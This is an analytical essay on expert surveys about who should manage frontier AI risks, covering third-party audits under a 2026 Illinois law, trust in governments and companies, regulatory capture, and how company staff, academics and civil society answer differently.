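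Respondents to the survey could propose practices that it had left out. One wanted mandatory standards for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another wanted labs to report to an international non-governmental organisation committed to human rights, and a third wanted citizens' assemblies to help decide how much risk is acceptable. Nearly all of the 50 suggestions came from one person each, so we can't infer from them how common these opinions were. But some respondents who endorsed a long list of company duties also wanted others to have power over companies.

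### Who audits developers in late 2026

When the experts answered in 2023, labs could choose whether to be audited. Before OpenAI released its model GPT-4, it commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test the model for abilities such as persuasion and long-term planning. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found that OpenAI had announced plans for more third-party audits, but found no similar statements from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They wrote that such a practice might become law after companies try it out, others come to see it as best practice, and standards bodies write it down.

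Illinois has reached the last of these steps, arguably without doing much of the third. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the act is the first in the United States to require annual audits of developers' safety practices by independent third parties. The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

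Both state requirements are binding, but the annual audits in Illinois are more than a year away. The Illinois act will bar companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, or about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, starting in January 2027, before the audits begin, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so private citizens can't sue under it. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers and far less for the largest.

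The act divides the work much as the experts did. Companies write a framework for handling catastrophic risks, independent auditors check that they follow it, and state officials receive the audit reports along with reports of serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. According to National Law Review, officials get the full audit reports and the public gets redacted summaries. Hunton's wording could also mean that officials get the redacted version, which would make it harder for them to judge whether an audit was thorough.

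The company's framework also describes how it defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance can catch a company that promised to test whether its model helps with biological weapons and then didn't. But a company that tests against a very lenient threshold may well pass. Outsiders would then be verifying a limit that the company had chosen, and the experts in the thresholds survey supported outside verification far more than they supported letting companies choose the limits.

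TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits for a related reason. Its representative told legislators that the bill would have private firms make highly subjective judgements about safety without national standards or certification to guide them, CBS News reports. The objection has some force, and the experts who preferred accredited auditors might have sympathised, but it supports writing standards as much as dropping audits. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work, and later amendments clarified what qualifications auditors need. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for audits, both supported the bill.

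In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that today's third-party assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in other industries, and they propose four levels of assurance. Some of them work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for the safety certification company UL Solutions. They know the work well, but some of their employers might get more business if the law required deeper audits.

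Under the Illinois act, the company hires the auditor, as in financial auditing. This arrangement failed when Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large fees from it. Both firms collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. Publishing a summary and sending reports to officials gives an auditor some reason to be careful, since others may later compare the report with what happened.

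The required audits also differ from the ones experts rated most highly. In 2023, third-party audits of models before deployment scored 1.80, while audits of a company's governance scored 1.34. A yearly check of whether a company follows its framework is closer to a governance audit, and a company could release three models to the public in a year before that check takes place. The act's requirements for outside testing of models are weaker. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks, and must report how far third parties were involved each time they deploy a new model. Based on Hunton's summary, companies still seem largely free to decide how much outside testing to do.

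## Whether experts trust these actors and expect them to do the job

People can want an actor to do a job without believing that it will do the job well. Suppose a village relies on a fire service with one engine, an hour away. In a survey, a villager may say that the fire service should put out house fires, but give it a low score for confidence. She may also want the village to have its own engine, but not expect it to get one by 2035.

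Most surveys of AI experts have asked who should act. A few have asked whom experts trust, or what they expect to happen.

### Whom machine-learning researchers trusted in 2019

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

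Trust in companies depended a good deal on the company. Later surveys that ask about "companies" in general don't capture these differences, because a respondent who trusts one developer and distrusts another has to give a single answer for both.

The high trust in international organisations can't have rested on much experience of them regulating AI. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and the G20 countries adopted theirs in June, but neither set was binding, and there were no international inspectors to check for dangerous models. It's easier to trust organisations that haven't yet had a chance to fail. Facebook, by contrast, had just been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users.

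These results give some support to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' suggestion that respondents to their survey, four years later, chose international bodies because they distrusted companies and governments. Researchers in 2019 trusted international organisations more than they trusted companies. But the two teams surveyed different people, and low trust in militaries doesn't necessarily mean low trust in a civilian regulator. The researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed in 2024 were much less keen on government funding for military AI than for AI in healthcare and education, so some of the distrust may be about what armies do rather than who runs them.

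### How much confidence American experts have

Pew Research Center asked about confidence more directly. Between August and October 2024, it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, selected from authors and presenters at 21 conferences on technical topics, business, policy or ethics. It also surveyed 5,410 American adults. Pew asked respondents how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

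| Confidence | Experts, in government | Experts, in companies | Public, in government | Public, in companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 13% | 16% | 7% | 8% |
| Some | 30% | 27% | 22% | 24% |
| Not too much | 44% | 39% | 41% | 39% |
| None | 9% | 16% | 21% | 20% |
| Not sure | 3% | 1% | 9% | 8% |

Among the experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the government and 55% had little or none in companies. The share with at least some confidence was 43% for both. The only clear difference was that more experts had no confidence at all in companies than in the government.

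Pew also asked which worried people more, that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among experts, 56% chose not far enough and 28% too far, while 16% weren't sure. (Readers who look this up should use Pew's full tables, because a passage in the report swaps the "not sure" figures for experts and the public.)

The surveys found moderate trust in most Western companies in 2019 and low confidence in US companies in 2024, but they can't establish a decline because they sampled different groups and used different wording. Pew's question also covered every American company that develops or uses AI, including a bank that uses it to screen loan applications, not just frontier developers.

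The experts' doubts about companies don't seem to come from pessimism about AI. Most (56%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, and 76% thought it was more likely to benefit than harm them personally. Since 55% had little or no confidence in companies, at least 11% must have held that view while also expecting a positive effect on the country.

Pew interviewed 30 of the experts at greater length. One, at a private company, said that companies have "a ton of responsibility" but doubted that this has much influence on what they build or how fast they release it. Another, at a university, had watched congressional hearings and concluded that the politicians didn't understand AI at all. This expert doubted that they could bring in enough specialists to regulate it, but still thought regulation was very important.

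### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. CFR emailed the survey to its members and to members of its network of foreign-policy institutes. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section.

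Among those who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. 73% considered themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39% said the same of technical developments in AI. Their forecasts about treaties therefore probably deserve more weight than their forecasts about AI models.

The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, shows what respondents were answering:

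| Result | What the question asked about 2035 |
|---|---|
| More than 80% expect fragmented governance | Where international AI governance will be on a scale from "fully coherent" to "fully fragmented" |
| 5% expect domestic institutions to keep pace | How well regulators, courts and civic infrastructure in different countries will have kept pace with AI capabilities |
| 75% expect nonstate actors to gain leverage | Whether nonstate actors will have more or less leverage relative to states as a result of AI |
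| Almost 70% name AI labs and large technology firms | Which type of nonstate actor is most likely to gain the most leverage |

The 80% figure counts everyone who chose a point on the fragmented side of the middle. The coherent end of the scale required all major countries to follow common, enforced rules, so a respondent who expected two large blocs, each with sensible rules of its own, could reasonably have counted as predicting fragmentation. Still, the typical answer was well below the middle. With full coherence as 100, half of the respondents chose 29 or lower.

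The 5% represents about 12 people, because fewer people finished that part of the survey. The other 95% did not necessarily expect institutions to lag, since they could also answer "neither lagging nor keeping pace". The question also covered courts and regulators in every country at once, so anyone who expected Singapore to cope and the United States to struggle had to average the two.

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, a shorter article by Brandt and Segal, reports the 75% figure under a heading about power shifting from states to labs. But the survey question defined nonstate actors broadly, including civil society groups, armed groups and criminal networks, so someone who expected AI to help drug cartels evade the police would also have answered "more leverage". Most respondents probably had companies in mind, given how many named labs and technology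 firms in the next question.

All four results are forecasts, so they are poor evidence of what the respondents want. An expert who has argued for a treaty for ten years may be the most pessimistic about getting one. Brandt and Segal blur this distinction slightly when they call CFR's respondents "similarly concerned" to the 74% of Americans who thought, in a March 2026 survey, that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Those Americans were judging what the government does now, and most of them presumably want it to do more. CFR's respondents were predicting how institutions will have done by 2035, and someone who opposes most regulation could make the same prediction without regret.

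### How an industry captures its regulator

CFR's respondents also worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. This can happen without bribes. Suppose an agency with five engineers has to judge whether a new model can help with cyberattacks, and the company that built the model has five hundred. The agency can't write good tests of its own, so it uses the company's, and it asks the company's staff when the results are hard to interpret. When an engineer leaves, the agency hires a replacement from the industry, because few other people have the experience, and the replacement expects to go back there in a few years. After a while the officials may sincerely see the risks as the company does.

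The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on the industry in a similar way, letting Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and critics said the agency had been too close to Boeing. A shortage of engineers at the agency could have led to much the same arrangement, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell whether a regulator lacks capacity or has been captured by the industry it oversees.

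A captured agency may also regulate heavily. Large developers can afford a $20 million licensing procedure, and they may welcome one that keeps out smaller rivals. So an expert who fears capture could answer Pew's question on regulation either way.

CFR's survey provides only modest evidence about how much experts fear capture. Brandt and Segal list it among the top concerns, along with labour market disruption and democratic backsliding, but give no percentage. The question offered only four specific answers, and these were three of them. It also asked where the gap between institutions and AI was most likely to cause social or political instability. An expert who thought capture almost certain might still choose labour market disruption, because mass layoffs are more likely to lead to protests than a quiet change in officials' attitudes.

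### Giving a job to an actor you doubt

The MIT panel rated governments and other governance actors as highly or primarily responsible for most AI risks, but most of the experts Pew surveyed have little confidence that the US government will regulate AI well. They are no more confident in companies. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, asked "Who's supposed to do it then?" after the host pointed out that people doubt both the companies and the government.

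Of the experts Pew surveyed, 56% feared too little regulation and 53% doubted that the government could regulate effectively, but these totals don't show how many held both views. The share could be anywhere from 9% to 53%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Similarly, the share who doubted both the government and companies could be anywhere from 8% to 53%. At the low end, most experts would distrust either the government or companies, but few would distrust both.

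At least 21% of the public must lack confidence in both the government and companies. The minimum is 13% for Democrats and 30% for Republicans, of whom 70% lack confidence in the government and 60% in companies. All three true shares could be much higher.

Experts who do hold both views aren't contradicting themselves. Suppose an agency would stop four out of ten dangerous releases. An expert who expected this would be right to say she had "not too much" confidence in it, but she should still want it to exist if nobody else would stop those four. Low confidence is a reason to take a job from an actor only if someone else would do it better, and Pew's experts had no more confidence in companies than in the government.

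Experts and others have suggested responding to this doubt by strengthening governments, relying on independent bodies, acting internationally, or leaving more of the work to companies. None of the surveys had respondents choose among these options, so the evidence for each is indirect.

### Strengthening governments

The university expert in Pew's interviews seems to belong here, since they consider regulation important but think Congress lacks the people to do it. So do the MIT panellists who named governments because only governments can make rules binding. If governments lack expertise, they can pay engineers more, buy computing power and build their own tests. An agency that can test a model itself depends less on what the company says about it.

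But the surveys don't show that most doubters are worried about a lack of expertise. Pew asked about confidence in the government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and a government can fail at that because it lacks skill or will. A respondent who expects lobbyists to weaken any law won't become more confident if the government hires more engineers. The worry about capture in the CFR survey also suggests that some experts doubt more than technical skill.

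CFR's respondents were predicting what will happen, and presumably many of them assumed that governments won't try very hard, so the 5% doesn't show that building up governments is hopeless. The MIT panel estimated what an effort would achieve, and it expected cost-effective measures to make a catastrophe from governance failure less likely. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so the MIT estimates don't refute CFR's respondents, but they suggest that experts can expect governments to fall behind and still think more effort would help.

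Governments may also be poor judges of their own readiness. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's report on its survey about AI and national security, quotes a foreword by the institute's head, Philip Reiner, and a retired general, Jack Shanahan. They cite the American defence strategist Andy Marshall, who argued that misjudging your own institution's ability to adapt is more dangerous than misjudging an adversary. This is a warning from two people with long experience of such institutions, not a survey result, but it gives a practical reason to have outsiders test whether a new agency can do its job.

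### Relying on independent bodies

Experts who distrust both governments and companies may want someone else to check AI systems. Respondents to the thresholds survey by Schuett and colleagues preferred that accredited third parties, rather than state actors, verify whether a system has passed a threshold. In 2019, scientific organisations were among the bodies that machine-learning researchers trusted most. Many members of the public in Britain and the United States also favour independent regulators or scientific bodies.

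Together, these findings are good evidence that independence appeals to people. They are weaker evidence that independent bodies would do the job well, since few have had real powers to inspect a frontier model. Pew didn't ask about independent bodies, so nobody knows whether its experts would have had more confidence in an independent inspectorate than in the government.

Independence also has limits, because independent bodies usually get their powers, and often their money, from someone else. A legislature that sets up a regulator decides what the regulator may inspect and how many people it can hire, so anyone who doubts the legislature should have some doubts about the regulator. Industry can capture an auditor it pays, much as it captures an agency. Skill is also a problem. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked one researcher what was most worrying about AI, the researcher answered that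 the leading edge of research is not in universities. If that's right, scientific bodies will also depend on companies for access and staff.

### Acting internationally

More than half of the AI researchers surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted international bodies to manage most of the risk, and the 2019 survey suggests that researchers trust such bodies. CFR's respondents, who understand diplomacy, mostly don't expect coherent international governance by 2035. Both views may be right, since international governance could be desirable but unlikely.

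CFR asked the foreign-policy experts who would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerges by 2035. The most common answer was an agreement between the United States and China, although a UN-led process was also an option. Brandt and Segal point out that a deal between two powers would leave out most of the world. Researchers who trust the UN are probably hoping for a more inclusive arrangement.

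More than 70% of CFR's respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The takeaways article describes an accident as the most likely trigger for change, but respondents were asked only how much each of seven events would matter if it happened within three years. A similar share said that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition. More surprisingly, 43% thought a treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands, perhaps because they pictured something like nuclear arms agreements. If they are right, inspectors would have fewer but more powerful developers to watch.

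### Leaving more to companies

Few experts in these surveys clearly favour leaving more to companies. The closest are the 28% of Pew's experts who worried more about too much regulation than too little. But only 16% of Pew's experts had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies, so at least 12% worried more about too much regulation without having that much confidence in companies. They may think bad rules would do more harm than irresponsible firms. One of Pew's interviewees, who worked at a nonprofit, wanted limited regulation so that the country could compete, but called it "wild" to have no guardrails at all.

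Another version of this idea lets companies decide how to make their systems safe and holds them liable when they fail. This is consistent with the UCL survey, in which two thirds of researchers would hold the creators of AI systems responsible for the systems' effects. The government then needs less technical skill in advance, but courts have to work out afterwards who caused the harm. Liability also does little to deter a company from taking a risk if the damages would far exceed what it could pay.

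If CFR's respondents are right about leverage, leaving more to companies now would also be hard to reverse. A government that waits until 2035 to see whether companies behave well may then have to regulate firms that have more power over it than they do now. That's an argument for giving regulators their powers early, even if they can't yet use them very well.

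## Whether academics, company staff, officials and civil society answer differently

Company employees who agree that AI developers should report to a regulator are assigning work to their own employer, whereas officials are assigning it to someone else. If answers depend strongly on where people work, a survey's average depends on who took part. Staff of leading AI companies made up about half of the panel in the 2023 survey on safety practices, but only 4% of the MIT panellists who named their type of employer.

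Most published comparisons of experts' answers by employer cover narrower questions than who should manage AI risk, such as whom a company should tell about a dangerous model.

### Private-sector respondents to the thresholds survey

Schuett and colleagues compared private-sector respondents to their thresholds survey with all other respondents. They list the five largest gaps among the statements for which the gap's confidence interval excluded zero. Scores are mean agreement on a scale from −2 to 2.

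| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else | Gap | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should pick out systems that need further scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 | −0.955 | −1.48 to −0.43 |
| Open models should have separate thresholds | −0.417 | 0.515 | −0.932 | −1.45 to −0.40 |
| A company should tell an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 | −0.833 | −1.35 to −0.31 |
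| The limits of existing model tests make it hard to set and check capability thresholds | 0.667 | 1.455 | −0.788 | −1.28 to −0.29 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 | −0.78 | −1.20 to −0.36 |

(The paper prints −0.148 as the start of the first interval. That must be a slip for −1.48, because −0.955 is exactly halfway between −1.48 and −0.43.)

The third statement bears most directly on who should manage the risks. Private-sector respondents still leaned towards telling an independent body, but much less than the others did. Such a report could seriously harm a company, since the body might ask it to delay the product, and the news might reach competitors or journalists. The list doesn't include the similar statement about telling the government, or the ones about red lines. If private-sector respondents simply disliked telling outsiders, the gaps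 on those statements should be large too, though they may have only just missed the list.

The last statement also affects who has power, because a company has less freedom to decide which capabilities are too dangerous if a parliament sets a risk threshold and engineers derive the capability threshold from it. But a respondent could equally reject the statement because they think nobody can yet estimate the risks well enough to derive a capability threshold from them.

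These gaps probably come from comparing only 12 people from the private sector with 33 others. Of the 116 respondents who gave their sector, 25 (21.6%) chose the private sector, but the average of 25 whole-number scores would be a multiple of 0.04, and the reported private-sector average of 0.667 isn't. All five private-sector averages are multiples of one twelfth, and the other five are multiples of one thirty-third. Groups of 24 and 66 would also fit, but only by coincidence. The groups may be smaller because the team dropped anyone who had skipped a statement. In a group of 12, one respondent switching from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would lower the average by a third of a point.

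Even if the sectors agreed on all 98 statements, about five of the gaps would have intervals that exclude zero by chance, assuming these are the usual 95% intervals. The five gaps in the table are stronger evidence of real differences, because each is at least three times its standard error, and chance seldom produces several gaps that large. They probably still exaggerate the true differences, as the largest of many noisy estimates usually do. The same 12 people also answered every statement, so one or two unusual respondents could have widened all five gaps.

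"Private sector" is also a broad label. It covers anyone in business, so a consultant who advises hospitals on chatbots is in the same group as an engineer at OpenAI.

### Why a missing gap doesn't prove agreement

None of the five statements is about who should set thresholds or check them. The sectors could still disagree on both, because a gap of 0.77 would have been slightly too small for the list. In that case, the overall averages limit how far apart the two groups could be. The table below assumes that the private sector's share was 21.6% and every gap was 0.77 in the direction that would suit companies.

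| Statement | Overall average | Private sector, if the gap were 0.77 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 | −0.83 | −1.60 |
| Governments and companies should set them | −0.03 | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| Stakeholder panels should set them | 1.08 | 0.48 | 1.25 |
| Accredited third parties should check systems | 1.28 | 0.68 | 1.45 |
| State actors should check systems | 0.89 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
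| Companies should have primary responsibility for safeguards | 0.48 | 1.08 | 0.31 |

Even with gaps this large, private-sector respondents would have opposed leaving thresholds to companies and supported accredited checkers, so those two results probably hold in both groups. The neutral average for governments and companies acting together may not describe either group, because it could combine moderate support from the private sector with slight opposition from everyone else. Responses on primary responsibility for safeguards, one of the most disputed statements in the survey, could be split in a similar way.

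The ranking may omit gaps larger than these. If the members of a group disagree widely enough among themselves, the interval includes zero and the statement is left out. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was unbalanced between the private sector and the rest, and that this may have affected the comparison.

The "everyone else" group also combines officials, academics and civil society. If the officials wanted governments to set thresholds alone and the civil society staff strongly opposed that, their answers would partly cancel out, and the group could have the same average as the private sector even though no two sectors agreed.

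### Lab staff, academics and civil society in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* treats academics and civil society as separate groups. Of its 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or non-profit organisations. Respondents could name more than one sector, and none named government.

In the paper's survey, lab staff agreed with the 50 proposed practices more than the other groups did. Their average agreement was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, and both differences were significant. This is surprising, since most of the practices would create work for the labs.

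The finding is doubtful, however. The paper also gives each group's average for every practice. Averaging those 50 numbers gives about 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics level with lab staff or slightly ahead. The number of people who answered the optional questions varied, but that can't explain a gap as large as 1.16 to 1.45.

The significance test is also flawed. It compares each rating from one group with each rating from the other and counts how often one group's rating is higher. Twenty-five lab staff and 13 people from civil society, rating 50 practices each, could form at most 812,500 pairs, but the paper prints a count of 1,106,715, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong. Counting ratings rather than people also makes the result look more certain than it is, because a respondent who tends to agree is counted up to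 50 times. Unless someone reanalyses the data, the claim that lab staff are keener on safety practices than other experts is unreliable.

The averages for single practices are more useful, though none of the differences between sectors was statistically significant.

| What labs should do | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits of models before deployment | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
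| Report safety incidents | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Pause training if a model is dangerous enough | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Notify parties whom a model will harm | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Let other labs examine models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

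The team found no reliable difference between the groups on any of the 50 practices after correcting for the number of tests. Lab staff supported third-party audits as firmly as everyone else. Their average support for notifying a state body before deployment was 0.90 below that of the academics. That gap is nearly three times its standard error, which would be convincing if it were the only one tested, but a gap that large is more likely to appear by chance among 50 tests.

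The thresholds survey also found company staff less willing than others to have companies inform a public body. The gaps are similar in size, with 0.55 for company staff against 1.23 for everyone outside the labs in 2023, and 0.5 against 1.333 in 2024. Either result alone could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to produce nearly the same gap in two surveys with different wording. Some people may have answered both surveys, and Schuett led both teams, so the second result isn't a fully independent confirmation. It is still the best evidence of a sector difference on a question about who should be involved.

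Company staff scored above zero in both surveys, so they differed from other respondents in how strong their support was. This difference seems to concern public bodies in particular. Lab staff were more willing than other respondents to let rival labs examine their models and to give independent researchers access to them. They may know who could do this work, and think that a state body would not know how to use the information. Academics and civil society may have worried that rival labs would be lenient with each other because each would be examined in turn.

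Academics were the group most in favour of registering training runs and notifying a state body, while civil society cared more about warning the people a model would harm. Each group had at most 13 people, so these differences are too uncertain to treat as findings, though they are worth testing in a larger survey.

### University and company researchers in larger surveys

The survey at University College London is large enough to detect small differences. O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' worries to depend on whether they worked in a university, a firm or the public sector. The differences they found were mostly small.

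Researchers at companies were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. When asked for their single greatest worry, 7% of them wrote about hype, compared with 4% of the others, and 9% wrote about jobs, compared with 7%. None of them named the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. Similar shares in each sector agreed that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks.

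Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. This was the most direct question on responsibility, but the team doesn't break down the answers by sector. University and research staff were 77% of the sample, so at least about 57% of them must have agreed, even if every researcher in industry and the public sector did too. Among that second group, anywhere from none to all could have agreed, so the two-thirds figure can't show whether company researchers accept responsibility for what they build.

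The question on training data is a better test of whether company staff answer in their employers' interest, because AI companies would find it very expensive to train models only on work whose creators have given explicit permission. Among researchers, 47% of academics and 43% of those in industry supported such a rule, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. The gap should have been much wider if employees simply defended their employers' profits. However, many industry researchers work for firms that don't train large models, and the rule would cost those firms little.

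The sectors differ more on trust. Pew found that American experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence in companies. But experts who differ on trust may still agree on who should act. A professor who distrusts companies may want them to do more testing because she thinks they do too little, and an engineer who trusts her own company may still want a regulator to deal with the others.

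The MIT study covered responsibility most directly, but its supplement doesn't break down the ratings by employer. The data are public, so others could compare the groups if the files include each expert's employer. Some groups would be very small, though, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. If the 9 frontier company staff were as likely as other experts to claim knowledge of dangerous capabilities, about four of them rated that risk. Saeri and colleagues also list 30 experts at other companies. Comparing all 39 company employees with the rest would be more practical, but many of the 39 work for firms that use AI rather than build it.

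Officials are even harder to study. The 2023 survey had none, the thresholds survey merged them with academics and civil society, and the MIT panel included 12. This gap is serious because experts want governments to do so much of the work. For a government planning to check frontier models, learning that most officials think their own agencies can't do it would matter more than hearing another hundred academics say the government should.

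### What a letter from company staff can show

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, is a different kind of evidence from a survey. It asks the US government to back an international effort to control the pace of frontier AI. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it at launch, while the 2023 survey reached 25 lab staff.

A letter can prove that at least a certain number of people in a group hold a view. This one shows that not all AI company staff want governments to stay out of their industry. Signing also shows more commitment than answering an anonymous survey, because an employee who puts her name to a demand that might slow down her own company takes some risk with colleagues and managers.

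But a letter can't show what share of staff agree. If the companies concerned had 10,000 employees between them, 1,100 signatures would be 11% of staff, but with 100,000 employees they would be about 1%. Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, worried about their jobs or disliked one sentence. A letter also records only agreement, and its organisers naturally approach the people most likely to sign. A survey that invites a random sample can at least count those who say no.

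The letter also gave signatories only one proposal to support, with no way to register disagreement. Some may have signed because it was the best proposal available, even if they would have preferred a national regulator or a binding agreement between companies. Signing is therefore good evidence that someone wants the US government to act internationally, but weak evidence that they want governments rather than companies to have the main responsibility.

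The letter seems to conflict with lab staff's lukewarm response in 2023 to the idea of notifying a state body. AI systems became far more capable in the three years between them, which may explain part of the difference. The two requests also affect a lab's rivals differently. A lab that notifies the state on its own gives up information and perhaps speed while its rivals give up nothing, but an international effort would slow the rivals too. An employee who fears a race could therefore gladly sign the letter and still think her company shouldn't take on such duties alone.

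### Interest, knowledge and who replies

Company staff may answer differently because a rule would cost their employer money, because they know things that outsiders don't, or because the people who choose to work for a company and reply to surveys tend to hold different views to begin with.

Self-interest would explain quite well why lab staff were less supportive of informing public bodies, since that duty would fall on companies. Two surveys found this gap. Lab staff were also less willing than others to say that labs should pause training when a model is dangerous enough. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because lab staff supported audits before deployment as strongly as academics did, and an audit could delay a product for much longer than notifying an agency.

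A company's interest is also often unclear. One participant in the public consultation that Schuett and colleagues analysed pointed out that compute thresholds let regulators concentrate on well-resourced developers and spare smaller ones. A small firm would then gain from a rule that burdened its larger competitors, and its staff should favour the rule if they answer out of self-interest. Similarly, separate thresholds for open models could hurt a company that lets anyone download its models and help one that keeps them private. A survey could test whether staff answer out of self-interest by recording whether a proposed rule would apply to their employer. If only the staff of affected companies opposed the rule, self-interest would be the likely reason.

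Differences in knowledge may better explain the disagreement about compute thresholds. Several participants in the consultation warned that developers can get around these thresholds, or that more efficient training methods soon make them obsolete. People who train models have probably seen this happen, and can doubt that compute is a good measure without objecting to scrutiny.

The disagreement about model tests is harder to interpret. Private-sector respondents were less worried about the tests' limits. They may know of better tests that companies haven't published, or they may have too much faith in methods their employers rely on. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step away. The engineers who run the tests should then be the most worried. But many of the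 private-sector respondents may be policy staff or managers, who read the test results without running the tests. If so, their greater confidence would fit the prediction. To check this, a survey would have to ask about respondents' jobs as well as their employers.

The third explanation is that researchers who already trust AI companies are more likely to join them, which could produce a gap even without differences in interests or knowledge. Suppose that 50 of 100 young researchers trust AI companies and 50 do not. Forty of the trusting ones and ten of the others take jobs at companies, and the rest stay at universities. A survey would then find that 80% of company researchers trust companies, compared with 20% of university researchers, even though nobody had changed their mind. This kind of selection probably accounts for part of the gap that Pew found.

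The way respondents are chosen can also hide differences between groups. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* invited people with a record of work on AI safety and governance, so its lab respondents were probably much more concerned about safety than the average employee of their companies. Many of them might have held the same opinions if they had worked at a university. If the survey had also included sales staff and product managers, the gap over notifying a state body might have been wider, and the agreement on audits might have disappeared.
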